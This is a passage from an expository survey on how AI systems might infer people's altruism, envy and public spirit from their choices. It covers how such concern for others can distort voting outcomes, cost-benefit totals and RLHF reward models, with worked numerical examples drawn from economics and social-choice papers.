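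Finally, the theory assumes that everybody has the same β. The learner will therefore infer that a person who chooses more consistently has more at stake. If the nurse's colleagues followed their preferences twice as closely as she does, the learner would infer that their gains are 12 and 4 instead of 6 and 2. It would then infer a λ of 0.25, half the true value, although it would still correctly infer how much she loses by working the late shift.

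### Different weights for different people

A learner could give each person a separate λ for everybody she deals with, but it would need far more data and would know nothing about how she treats newcomers. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, avoid this by deriving the weights from a few general principles. They wanted to explain how children learn whose interests count from watching a handful of adults. Their utility function is

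U = (1 − w) × r_self + w × (sum of a_j × r_j over everybody else)

where w is the weight on others and a_j is the weight on person j. The weight a_j is a sum with one part for each relationship that holds between the two people. The relationships are being family, belonging to the same group, having helped each other, belonging to a wider circle of cooperative people, and simply being a person. There is also room for personal attachments that no principle covers.

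Suppose a woman puts a weight of 0.5 on herself, 0.3 on family, 0.15 on her own group and 0.05 on people in general. Her sister, who belongs to the same group, gets 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.5, while an outsider gets 0.05. To find λ for each of them, we multiply these totals by w, which is also 0.5, and divide by the woman's weight on herself. This gives a λ of 0.5 towards the sister and 0.05 towards the outsider. If a cousin moves to town, the learner can predict how she will treat him before it has seen them together.

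The model is hierarchical, meaning the learner also estimates what is typical of each group and uses this as its starting point for every member, so it needs fewer observations of each person. But if it infers that a group is typically selfish, it will infer that a generous member is selfish too until it has enough observations of her.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model only on a simulated society of 20 agents. The learner observed 500 to 2,000 decisions, mostly by its family and group. The model inferred their principles quickly, but its estimates for outsiders remained uncertain. Some decisions traded the agent's own welfare against another's, while others traded welfare between two other people. Decisions of the second kind keep the agent's self-interest out of the inference, but they show only how she ranks other people, not how much she would give up for any of them.

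*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) later tested the framework on human judgments from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. The model used eight judgments from each respondent to learn weights on features such as being young, being a doctor or crossing on a red light, then predicted the other five. Training it on more respondents improved its predictions for each one. Kim and colleagues attribute part of its accuracy to the group estimate, which a version that treated every respondent separately could not use. The model's predictions were also least certain for the dilemmas that took people longest to answer, even though it had not used the response times.

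These results support the claim that a learner can infer moral weights from a few judgments per person if it has many people to learn from. They don't test whether the learner can separate r from λ, because the visitors were never in the car or on the crossing and didn't have to give anything up.

### Human choices with an altruism term

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, tested the altruism term on people whose own payoffs were at stake. They had 73 students play repeated dictator games with one another. In each game, one student chose between two options, each with a payoff for both players, and the other predicted the choice.

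The payoffs were random numbers of points between 1 and 5, so their total varied. This makes it possible to distinguish altruism from guilt, the dislike of being ahead. In a standard dictator game, a person divides a fixed sum, so every euro she gives away raises the other's payoff by one and reduces her lead by two. If λ is her altruism weight, each euro she gives is worth λ + 2 × guilt to her. As long as they are ahead, an altruist with λ = 0.6 and no guilt will therefore behave exactly like somebody with a guilt of 0.3 and no altruism.

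| Choice (own payoff, other's payoff) | Altruist (λ = 0.6) | Dislikes inequality (guilt 0.3, envy 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) rather than (5, 1) | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| (3, 5) rather than (3, 3) | +1.2 | −0.6 |

With payoffs like the second pair, the altruist wants the other player to have more and the person who dislikes inequality doesn't.

Stanley and colleagues compared 526 utility functions using a score that rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters, and they treat a difference of 10 points as decisive. Adding an altruism term improved the score by an average of 448 points across 178 pairs of functions that otherwise matched. Terms for inequality also improved the score, even in functions that already had an altruism term. The best function contained self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, along with exponents that allow large amounts to count more or less than proportionally. Most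 students gave a stranger's payoff a positive weight under this function, but weighted their own about nine times as much. That would make λ roughly 0.11 if the exponents were all 1. A learner without terms for inequality would probably have inferred a different λ for the same students, because it would have included the effects of their guilt and envy.

This is good evidence that leaving out concern for others makes a model of human choices worse, though the scores also covered the students' predictions about one another. The weights are less certain. The students earned course credit and had eight seconds for each choice. They also met the same partners repeatedly in changing roles, so some of their generosity may have been meant to get them treated well later. A function of a different form fit about half of the students better.

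The payoffs were also on the screen, so the learner only had to estimate how much weight the students gave to each one. The scheduling system would have to find out how good an option was for the nurse. Villin and Dimitrakakis solved that harder problem, but only for simulated agents.

In a separate experiment, Stanley and colleagues had 83 people predict the choices of four computer characters. One wanted the highest total, one wanted only its own points, one wanted to beat the other player and one wanted to lose points. The first three all took an option that gave them 4 points more and the other player 2 more. To distinguish the selfish character from the competitive one, an observer had to see a choice in which harming the other player meant giving up points. The competitive character gave up 2 points to make the other player lose 4, and the selfish one did not. A learner can infer almost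 nothing about λ from choices in which everybody's interests agree, which may be most of what it sees in daily life.

### Which variations separate the motives

Even a correct λ may not measure concern for others. If the nurse takes the late shift because she thinks it is her turn, or because she likes to think of herself as a good colleague, a model with only r and λ will attribute her choice to λ. Separating these motives requires situations in which they lead to different choices.

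Suppose three people can each pay 2 so that a stranger receives 6. The first is an altruist with λ = 0.5. The second gets 3 from doing her duty, and the third gets 3 from feeling generous. Each has a net gain of 1 from paying, so all three pay. The next table shows what they would do if the researcher changed one feature of the situation.

| Change | Altruist | Acts from duty | Wants to feel generous |
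|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger receives 2, not 6 | Keeps the money | Pays, if she thinks the duty is the same | Pays |
| Somebody else will pay if she doesn't | Keeps the money | Pays, if she thinks it is her part to do | Pays |
| One payment achieves nothing, but the stranger benefits if everybody pays | Keeps the money unless hers would complete the total | Pays | Pays, if it still feels generous |
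| She can keep the money without learning whether this hurts the stranger | Finds out, if that is easy | Finds out, if she thinks she should | Prefers not to know |

The third change comes closest to isolating duty. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, turned the question "What if everybody did that?" into a computational model. On this view, an act that is harmless when one person does it can be wrong because it would be harmful if everyone did it. For example, one walk across a new lawn leaves no mark, but a hundred would kill the grass. Somebody who goes round the lawn when nobody is watching can't be doing it for the sake of the grass, so she must be following a rule or like to see herself as someone who does.

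It is harder to tell whether a person is motivated by self-image or by duty. The best method so far is to hide information and let people choose whether to see it, as in the Innsbruck experiment on carbon offsets. Not knowing protects a person's self-image but doesn't fulfill a duty to consider the consequences. The method still can't identify people who avoid the information because they don't think they have that duty.

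A small payment to the stranger wouldn't show whether people act from concern for the stranger or from duty, because they may consider the size of the benefit when deciding what their duty is, as voters seemed to in Feddersen and colleagues' study. A learner should therefore vary several features of the choice independently and estimate all the motives together, instead of treating one change as a test of one motive.

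Most of these variations are hard to carry out, because each requires somebody to gain or lose something real. Changing the group is much easier. Hospitals already rotate staff and schools reshuffle classes, so a developer would only need to record who was affected by each choice and what was at stake for them. These records could show that the nurse dislikes late shifts and takes them either for her colleagues' sake or out of duty. To find out which, the hospital could sometimes tell her that somebody else has already offered to take the late shift.

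## Adding up preferences that already include other people

A hospital ward has one rota, so its scheduling system has to combine all the nurses' preferences. Suppose the system knows how good each shift is for each nurse and how much she cares about her colleagues. If a nurse wants the late shift only so that a colleague can have the early one, the system could count that wish as hers, or leave it out because the colleague's own preference for the early shift is already in the total. Counting such wishes tends to help when the system knows only how people rank the options, but it can do harm when the system adds up utilities.

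### Elections that miss how much people care

Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, describe 100 voters choosing between two options, a and b. Half get a utility of 1 from a and 0 from b. The other half get 0 from a and 100 from b. The vote is tied, and if the tie-break favours a, total welfare is 50 instead of the 5,000 that b would have brought. The rankings don't show which half has more at stake, and the loss has no limit, because the second group's utility from b could be a million instead of 100.

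Distortion measures this loss. A voting rule's distortion is the welfare of the best option divided by the welfare of the winner, in the worst case over all the utilities voters might have. If voters rank options by their own utility alone, and these utilities can be anything, distortion is infinite for every rule that picks a winner from rankings without using chance.

Flanigan and colleagues then assume that voters have some public spirit. Voter i ranks the options by

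v_i = (1 − γ_i) × u_i + γ_i × average welfare

where u_i is her own utility, which earlier sections called r, and the average covers all voters including her. In a large electorate, a public spirit of γ corresponds to an altruism weight of λ = γ/(1 − γ), so a voter with γ = 0.5 gives the others' average interest as much weight as her own.

In the example, average welfare is 0.5 under a and 50 under b. A voter in the first group therefore values a at (1 − γ) + 0.5γ and b at 50γ. She switches to b when γ exceeds 1/50.5, or about 0.02, and one such switch would break the tie. Even with her own utility weighted almost 50 times as heavily as the average, she switches because b benefits the other half so much.

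Rankings don't record how strongly voters feel. Public spirit puts this information back, because a voter who cares about others can consider how strongly she thinks they feel when she ranks the options.

### How much a little public spirit achieves

The same reasoning limits the damage in any election. Suppose at least half of the voters rank the winner above the best option, and everyone's public spirit is γ. Each of these voters sees that the best option has higher average welfare, so she must get enough out of the winner herself to make up for it. Adding up what they must get gives

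welfare of best option / welfare of winner ≤ 2(1 − γ)/γ + 1

At the switching point, γ = 1/50.5, this limit is exactly 100, which equals the ratio in the example, so no tighter limit is possible for two options.

With more options, the limit depends on the voting rule. Plurality elects the option with the most first places. Borda gives an option points for its position on each ballot. Copeland elects the option that wins the most head-to-head majority contests. The Copeland winner may lose head-to-head to the best option, but it then at least ties with some third option that at least ties with the best one. The limit above therefore applies twice, and the limit for Copeland is its square. For plurality and Borda with m options, the limit is m(1 − γ)/γ + 1. In these formulas, γ is the value for the least public-spirited voter.

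| Lowest γ | Copeland, any number of options | Plurality and Borda, 10 options | Plurality and Borda, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 361 | 91 | 901 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 11 | 101 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 26 |

Flanigan and colleagues also construct elections that reach, or come arbitrarily close to, the Copeland and plurality bounds, and others that nearly reach the Borda bound. Under the veto rule, which elects the option that the fewest voters rank last, distortion stays infinite even when voters are public-spirited, unless they care only about average welfare.

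A bound that depends on the least public-spirited voter is useless if even one person is completely selfish, so Flanigan and colleagues prove versions that allow for selfish voters. Copeland's bound holds even if almost half of voters are selfish. If a quarter of voters have γ = 0 and the rest have at least 0.5, it rises from 9 to 25. The bounds for Plurality and Borda hold only if fewer than one in m voters are selfish, where m is the number of options. With 10 options, that is less than a tenth of the electorate.

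Voters also misjudge how an option would affect them and others. If they overestimate their own utility or average welfare by up to a factor of two, and apply more public spirit to some options than to others, with γ never below 0.5, Copeland's bound is 64, a weak but finite guarantee.

These results don't cover voters who want to hurt others, a problem that Flanigan and colleagues leave for later work. The results also describe worst cases, and an ordinary election may go much better than the bound. Flanigan and colleagues recommend deliberation, in which citizens discuss a decision before voting on it, and cite studies in which deliberation increased public spirit or empathy. Even if organisers can find out which option has the highest welfare, Flanigan and colleagues say that simply choosing it might seem undemocratic, because voters are entitled to decide how much weight the common good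 deserves.

### When more public spirit makes the result worse

A rise in public spirit can still lower welfare in a particular election. Suppose nine people choose among three options by plurality.

| Voters | Utility from a | Utility from b | Utility from c | Vote at γ = 0 | Vote at γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 | a | a |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | b | b |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 10 | c | b |
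| Total welfare | 60 | 48 | 20 | | |

When everyone is selfish, option a wins with four votes and gives the highest welfare. At γ = 0.3, the last two voters switch from c to b, because b is much better for the others and only slightly worse for themselves. Option b then wins by five votes to four, and total welfare falls from 60 to 48. Option b gives higher welfare than c, but the switch defeats a, which gives higher welfare than either. If γ rose to 0.9, everyone would vote for a.

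A different voting rule wouldn't solve this. Suppose a rule never elects an option that everyone ranks below some other one. Flanigan and colleagues prove that, with three or more options, such a rule can guarantee that more public spirit never lowers welfare in any election only if it is a dictatorship. More public spirit does improve the worst case. If all voters have the same level of public spirit, γ, raising it never increases the distortion of any voting rule. For Copeland and plurality, the same is true when only some voters become more public-spirited.

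### Adding up utilities

An AI system that has learned people's utilities, and not just their rankings, already knows how much each person has at stake. Public spirit then brings no new information, and it can distort the total. Adding up the formula for v_i over all n people gives

sum of v_i = sum of (1 − γ_i) × u_i + (sum of γ_i) × average welfare

The sum of the γ's is n times their mean, and average welfare is the sum of the u's divided by n. The two n's cancel, which leaves

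sum of v_i = sum of (1 − γ_i + mean γ) × u_i

If everybody has the same level of public spirit, γ, each person's interest gets a weight of 1, and the sum ranks the options correctly. Flanigan and colleagues use this in one of their proofs. If γ varies, a person's weight is above 1 when they have less public spirit than average and below 1 when they have more.

Suppose one person has γ = 0 and another has γ = 0.8, so the mean is 0.4. The selfish person's interest gets a weight of 1.4, and the public-spirited person's gets 0.6.

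| | Selfish person's utility (u) | Public-spirited person's utility (u) | Total welfare | Sum of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 5 | 0 | 5 | 7.0 |
| Option Y | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4.8 |

Y produces more welfare, but a system that adds up what the two people want will choose X, even if it has both people's preferences right. The sum counts the selfish person's interest twice, once through his own preference and once through hers. It counts her interest only through her own preference, and at a reduced weight.

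The size of the effect depends on how the system scales utilities. The public-spirited person would make the same choices if her utility were her own interest plus 2/3 of the other person's, which is the λ form from earlier sections. The sums would then be 8.3 for X and 8 for Y, so X would barely win. Her choices can't show which scale is right, so a system that compares people has to assume one.

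In the λ form, a person's weight in the total is 1 plus all the concern that other people have for her. Somebody with a large and devoted family therefore counts for more than somebody without one. Ill will lowers a person's weight. If 20 neighbours each count a gain of 1 to a newcomer as a loss of 0.1 to themselves, the newcomer's weight is 1 − 2 = −1, and the system would treat harm to her as an improvement.

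### Double counting in budgets and votes

In *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993), the economist Paul Milgrom argued that cost-benefit analysis can justify projects that shouldn't go ahead if it adds what people would pay out of sympathy for others to what those others would pay for themselves.

Suppose a ramp would cost $15 and is worth $12 to Carl, who uses a wheelchair. His friend Dana values his gains at half their worth to him, so she tells a surveyor that the ramp is worth $6 to her. The total of $18 exceeds the cost, so the project passes. But Carl and Dana can't split the cost in a way that leaves both better off. If Carl pays $12, he gains nothing overall, so Dana has no gain of his to enjoy and loses the $3 she pays. If Carl pays less, Dana pays more, and her pleasure at his gain makes up only half of the difference. The surveyor counted Dana's sympathy for Carl's benefit but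 left out her sympathy for his share of the cost.

This objection depends on what Dana cares about. In 1991 the economist Michael Jones-Lee, writing on how to value other people's safety, showed that such payments should count when people care about a particular good for others rather than their overall welfare. If Dana wants Carl to be able to get around, whatever it costs him, she gets her $6 of satisfaction regardless of who pays. If Carl pays $11 and Dana pays $4, he gains $1 and she gains $2. Much concern for strangers is probably like this. People who support a clinic usually want the sick to get treatment, and would be less willing to give the patients cash to spend as they liked.

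In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what a person gets herself, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. Utilitarianism appeals to many people because it treats everyone as an equal. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences undermines this equal treatment, because how much somebody gets would then depend partly on how much others like or respect her.

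One of Dworkin's examples is a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 residents value the pool at 10 each and 50 value the theatre at 10 each. Another 10 never swim but admire athletes, and value the pool at 15 each. The pool wins by 550 to 500 if all preferences count, but the theatre wins by 500 to 400 if only personal preferences count. Dworkin objected to the first result, even though the admirers mean well, because each swimmer benefits from someone else's preference on her behalf as well as from her own.

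H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied in 1979 that this isn't double counting, because each of the 10 admirers is a separate person with one preference, and ignoring it would leave them out of the decision. Hart is right that no one is counted twice, but the swimmers' interest does get extra weight. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the total is supposed to measure. If it measures how far people get what they want, the admirers' wishes belong in it, but if it measures how well off people are, we need to know why the admirers want the pool.

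If the admirers would enjoy watching the swimmers, their preference reflects what Sen calls sympathy. The pool makes them better off, and their enjoyment is as real as anyone else's. If they would get nothing from the pool but think a town ought to have one, their preference reflects what he calls commitment, and counting it as welfare overstates the benefit. Likewise, X is the worse option only if the public-spirited person's concern doesn't affect how well off she is, and her choices can't show whether it does.

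Leaving out all external preferences would also ignore concerns that people have good reason to hold. Children, animals and future generations don't supply training data, so other people's concern may be the only way their interests enter the total, and including it wouldn't count those interests twice. This suggests leaving out concern for people whose own preferences are already in the data and keeping concern for those whose preferences are not, although a system would need to know whom each preference is about.

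The system would also need to separate each person's own interest from their concern for others, which requires the kind of data described in the previous section. If it wrongly attributes a nurse's preference for late shifts to kindness and removes that preference, it deletes one of her own interests.

### Removing ill will

Fewer people would defend counting malicious preferences. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that a social total should exclude clearly antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that we take other people's preferences into account out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person's other preferences would still count. Harsanyi later proposed excluding external preferences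 in general.

The two proposals give different results. Suppose a hostile person has λ = −0.5 towards a kind one, who has λ = 0.5 towards him.

| Preferences that count | Weight on the hostile person's interest | Weight on the kind person's interest | Gain to the kind person that outweighs a gain of 1 to the hostile one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| All except ill will | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
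| Own interest only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all preferences count, the hostile person's interest has three times the weight of the kind person's. Removing his ill will halves the gap in the last column, but he still gets more weight because her kindness to him remains in the total. Someone who wants both to count equally therefore has to remove the kind preferences too, or at least correct for them.

It is also hard to decide which preferences are antisocial. A tenant who wants her landlord fined may be spiteful, or she may believe he broke the law. A worker who objects to a colleague's higher pay may be envious or have a fair complaint. Somebody has to judge the reasons behind these preferences, and people with power over the system may find it convenient to classify their critics' complaints as resentment.

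Stuart Russell, who helped introduce inverse reinforcement learning, discusses altruism, malice and envy in *Human Compatible* (2019). He imagines a world of two people, Alice and Bob, in which Alice's overall utility is her own well-being plus a caring factor (the λ of earlier sections) times Bob's. Russell agrees with Harsanyi about negative values of λ and thinks designers may, with caution, have machines ignore any satisfaction Alice gets from Bob's losses.

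Envy and pride are harder. Russell adds them as reactions to the difference between the two people:

U_Alice = w_A + C × w_B − E × (w_B − w_A) + P × (w_A − w_B)

where w_A and w_B are Alice's and Bob's well-being, C is how much she cares about him, E is her envy and P is her pride in being ahead. Collecting terms gives

U_Alice = (1 + E + P) × w_A + (C − E − P) × w_B

If Alice's caring (C) is 0.3 and her envy (E) and pride (P) are both 0.2, Bob's well-being has a weight of −0.1 in her preferences. She prefers him to be worse off, even though she cares about him. In this formula, envy and pride have the same effect on her attitude to Bob as malice.

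Russell doesn't conclude that machines should ignore envy and pride. These feelings play a large part in people's self-esteem, and people value many goods partly because others don't have them. A system that gave these feelings no weight would change what many people get from their achievements and possessions.

The formula also makes it hard for a learner to tell motives apart, because Alice's choices depend only on the ratio between the two weights, which here is −0.1 to 1.4, or about −0.07. A person without envy or pride who felt slight malice, with C = −0.07, would make the same choices. A designer who wanted to remove malice but keep envy couldn't do so from these choices alone. Fehr and Schmidt's formula would make the two easier to separate, because it applies envy only when a person is behind, while malice would also affect her choices when she is ahead.

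### What a reward model does with concern

Reward models raise the same question because, in RLHF, developers normally fit one set of scores to comparisons from many annotators. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user, who may not resemble any real user.

The mythical user's scores follow a familiar voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, a reward model ranks each answer by its Borda score, which here is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to another answer drawn at random. Some developers first reduce each set of comparisons to a majority verdict, in which case the ranking follows the Copeland rule. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable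 Social Choice* that training can apply the Borda rule even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

Flanigan and colleagues' bounds are a reason to compare the two methods on real data, but they don't prove that majority verdicts are better. They seem to favour the Copeland version because a language model can give a practically unlimited number of answers, and only Copeland's bound doesn't grow with that number. However, the bounds assume that voters submit complete and consistent rankings, whereas annotators compare a few answers and sometimes choose at random.

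Randomness in annotators' choices gives a reward model some information about how strongly they prefer an answer. Suppose 60% of annotators get a utility of 0.2 from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 40% get 1 from B and nothing from A. Average utility is 0.12 for A and 0.4 for B. If annotators follow the logistic rule with β = 1, those with little at stake choose almost at random, A wins only 44% of the comparisons, and the reward model correctly scores B higher. With β = 10, nearly everyone picks their favourite, A wins 53%, and the reward model scores A higher. The more careful annotators produce a worse result because their choices no longer show who cares more.

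Gölz and colleagues calculate how bad this can get when utilities lie between 0 and 1. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 when β is large. With β = 10, this means that the best possible average utility could be about five times what the method achieves in the worst case. RLHF does worse, with a distortion of at least about β and at most some multiple of β². Developers normally keep the trained model close to the original one. Under this constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently. Nash learning, a method that looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average, still achieves the best possible distortion of about β/2 under these conditions.

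Public-spirited annotators would reduce the problem. In the example with β = 10, the 60% would need a γ of only about 0.08 for B to win. They would still lean towards A, but less firmly, and the comparisons would again show that the others have more at stake. This calculation applies Flanigan and colleagues' formula to the setting of Gölz and colleagues, whose users are not public-spirited, so it is not a result from either paper.

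Concern for others can distort a reward model just as it distorts a sum. When β times each annotator's utility gap is small, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the relevant range, so the share of comparisons an option wins depends mainly on the sum of the annotators' utility gaps. Suppose the selfish person and the public-spirited person compare X and Y from the earlier example, with β = 0.1. If both were selfish, Y would win 53% of the comparisons. With γ = 0.8, the public-spirited person's gap in favour of Y shrinks from 8 to 2.8, so she picks Y 57% of the time instead of 69%, and X wins 53% of the comparisons overall.

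*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooled RLHF has the same average effect as answering each request by picking a random annotator and copying her choice. This result depends on assumptions, including that the training requests match those that users later make. An annotator with strong preferences chooses more consistently, so she has more effect, and anyone can therefore gain by exaggerating. A person who weighs both sides and finds the decision close will have less effect than someone who considers only himself.

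To correct for uneven concern, a developer has to estimate it first, and pooled comparisons don't allow that. If answers A and B each win half the time, the annotators may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer A and the other half B. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to tell such populations apart, under certain assumptions about the form of people's utilities. The developer would then know how strongly annotators prefer each answer, but not how much of that preference is concern for others.

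Wojtowicz and colleagues propose using public spirit as a limit on what the system may do to people. The system maximises average utility, but it may impose a loss on someone only if

(1 − γ) × her loss ≤ γ × gain in average utility

With γ = 0.2, a loss of 1 to her must be offset by an average gain of at least 4. The designer chooses γ and applies it to everybody, so nobody loses protection by being kinder than others. But the average can still count people's concern for others twice if the utilities in it already include that concern.

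In some applications, people's preferences are almost entirely about others. Wojtowicz and colleagues test their methods on four sets of human choices, including decisions about which of two patients should get a kidney and the driverless-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine. They report the "welfare" of the people who made these choices. But those people were judging what should happen to others, so the figures measure how closely a system follows their wishes, not how well off it makes them. Excluding external preferences would remove almost all of the kidney and driverless-car data. These respondents are better understood as advisers than as people with a stake in the result, and a system can ask advisers to disregard their own interest instead of trying to subtract their concern for others.

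Someone still has to decide which preferences count, and how much. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, accept that different groups' preferences may deserve different weights and argue that these weights should be set democratically, for instance by a citizens' council with expert advice. This would make the choice more legitimate than if a developer made it alone. But the council members' votes would also express external preferences. If most of them disliked the newcomer in the earlier example, they could vote to give her interests no weight.

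## Normative models of what people value

If a council voted to give a newcomer's interests no weight, its decision would accurately reflect its members' preferences. Anyone who thinks the decision is wrong needs a normative model, which is an explicit account of which preferences or values should guide an AI system and how much weight each should get. The model might correct people's preferences for mistakes, use what people would want if they were impartial, or replace preferences with norms or values.

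### What is wrong with following preferences

Gabriel compares the six aims listed in the first section as targets for an AI system, mostly one that serves a single person.

| What the system follows | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The user decides | The system may take them too literally, as when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold |
| Expressed intentions | The system understands what the user meant | The user may be misinformed or mean harm |
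| Revealed preferences | The system can act without waiting for instructions | People choose badly, and some want to hurt others |
| Informed preferences | Missing facts and poor reasoning no longer matter | A well-informed person can still want to do harm |
| Interests | The system won't help people harm themselves | Theft may be in the user's interest |
| Values | The user can decide within limits that protect others | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

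In *Individual preferences and social justice*, de Vita argues that preference satisfaction is a poor foundation for judgments about justice, which need a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's subjective view. His doubts about revealed preferences go beyond the difficulty of inferring them. People choose things that harm them, for example because of addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, including in private. And preferences adapt to circumstances. If a hospital cleaner has only ever had night shifts and has stopped asking for anything else, a scheduling system that learns from staff requests would keep giving her nights because she expects so little.

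Gabriel favours values as the target for AI alignment. He thinks developers need principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, and that they don't have to discover the true moral theory first.

Most technical research does not address this problem. Of the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed, 91% did not name a specific group whose values the system should follow, and 87% used utility maximisation. Smart and colleagues argue that researchers who optimise preferences have adopted a theory of value, even if they never define "value". In this theory, values belong to individuals, stay the same over time and fit on a single scale.

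The point about the single scale is a good one, because a reward model gives each answer one number, which implies some rate of trade-off between honesty and kindness even if nobody chose that rate. But Smart and colleagues overstate their case when they say economic theory assumes people are entirely self-interested, since Andreoni and Miller's utility function gives weight to a stranger's payoff. The review's finding that just 3% of papers described values "thickly", in their social context, rather than "thinly", is also weak evidence. Pairs of readers agreed on that classification only 53% of the time, compared with 84% for whether a paper used utility maximisation.

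### Correcting preferences for mistakes

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge a person's welfare from her choices even when the choices conflict. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation, such as the figure already filled in on a form, that may affect her choice but shouldn't affect anyone's judgment of how good the options are for her. By their criterion, option A is better for her than option B if she never chooses B when she could have A, whatever the conditions. If she chooses A under some conditions and B under others, the criterion leaves the two unranked.

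Suppose a worker can save 0%, 3%, 8% or 50% of her pay. She stays at 0% or 3% if that figure is already on the form, and writes in 8% if the form is blank. She never picks 50%, so the criterion ranks the other three as better for her than 50%, but doesn't rank them against one another. An economist can go further by leaving out choices she probably made without understanding them. If a survey shows that she never read the forms with a figure on them, only her choice of 8% remains.

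This method needs choices among the same options under different conditions, and evidence about what people noticed and understood. *Full-Stack Alignment* objects that preferences alone can't show which conditions are ancillary. The objection is correct, and it matters a great deal for concern for others. Suppose one person, like Klockmann and colleagues' dictators, would give up at most 65 cents to get the other player a euro if she alone trained the algorithm, but at most 34 cents if she was one of a hundred. If the number of contributors is an ancillary condition, giving is better for her when it costs less than 34 cents, and keeping the money is better when giving costs more than 65. Between these amounts, the criterion doesn't determine which is better. But if she feels guilty when she alone is responsible, the number of contributors affects how good the outcome is for her, so it may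 not be ancillary.

The criterion also treats whatever she consistently chooses as better for her. It would therefore count a sacrifice she makes out of what Sen calls commitment as a gain in her welfare.

Another way to correct preferences is to work out what somebody would want if she reasoned well and knew the facts. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* distinguishes such informed preferences from actual ones and applies the distinction to drug addiction. Better information can change what a person does for others even if she cares about them no more than before. Suppose the resident choosing a site for the bus stop gives her neighbours' average benefit a weight of λ = 0.2 and believes that site B, down the road, is worth only 3 to them on average. Her utility for B is then 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6, which is less than the 5 for site A at her door, so she would choose A.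 If she knew that B was really worth 10 to them on average, her utility for it would be 6, so her informed preference is for B.

To use informed preferences, a system has to identify what a person got wrong and predict what she would otherwise have chosen. Such predictions are hard to check. In the Innsbruck experiment on carbon offsets, the choices of people who clicked to see the consequences don't show what the others would have done with the information. A system that corrected for the others' ignorance might also override a wish not to know.

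There may not be a single informed preference to predict. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering a question. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Both figures give the same information, so neither answer is better informed. A person's values can also change for reasons other than new facts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who practises an art form to appreciate it better. Neither her earlier nor her later taste is a mistake, so correcting mistakes doesn't settle which one an assistant should serve.

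Information does not remove ill will either. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harming others. The hostile resident could know everything about her neighbours and still have λ = −0.5.

### Taking an impartial view

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, distinguished a person's subjective preferences from her ethical preferences. Her subjective preferences are those she actually has, whether selfish or kind. Her ethical preferences are those she would have if she considered only impersonal reasons, which most people may rarely do.

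Harsanyi made "impersonal" precise by asking what someone would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected. Suppose a hospital manager compares two rotas for a ward with three nurses. The numbers measure how good each rota is for each nurse.

| | First nurse | Second nurse | Third nurse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rota X | 2 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Rota Y | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The argument then runs as follows.

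1. The manager imagines that she will become one of the three nurses, with a probability of 1/3 for each.
2. She judges each nurse's position by that nurse's tastes, not her own. If the third nurse loves working nights, a rota full of nights is good in that position even if the manager would hate it.
3. Each rota is now a lottery. A rational person who faces lotteries chooses the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible utility multiplied by its probability.
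4. Rota X has an expected utility of 2/3 + 9/3 + 10/3 = 7, and rota Y has 5, so she prefers X.

Because the probabilities are equal, expected utility equals average utility. Someone with ethical preferences in Harsanyi's sense therefore ranks policies by the average utility of the people they affect.

Rawls thought that people who don't know their position should instead protect whoever ends up worst off. He would pick rota Y, which gives the first nurse 4 instead of 2. Kariv and Zame (2009) trace the disagreement to how the two men treat uncertainty. Harsanyi assigns a probability to each position, while Rawls thought the chooser had no basis for doing so. Harsanyi's chooser can still dislike risk. If the outcomes were amounts of money, she could value the first 1,000 euros more than the tenth 1,000, and the utilities she averages would already reflect this.

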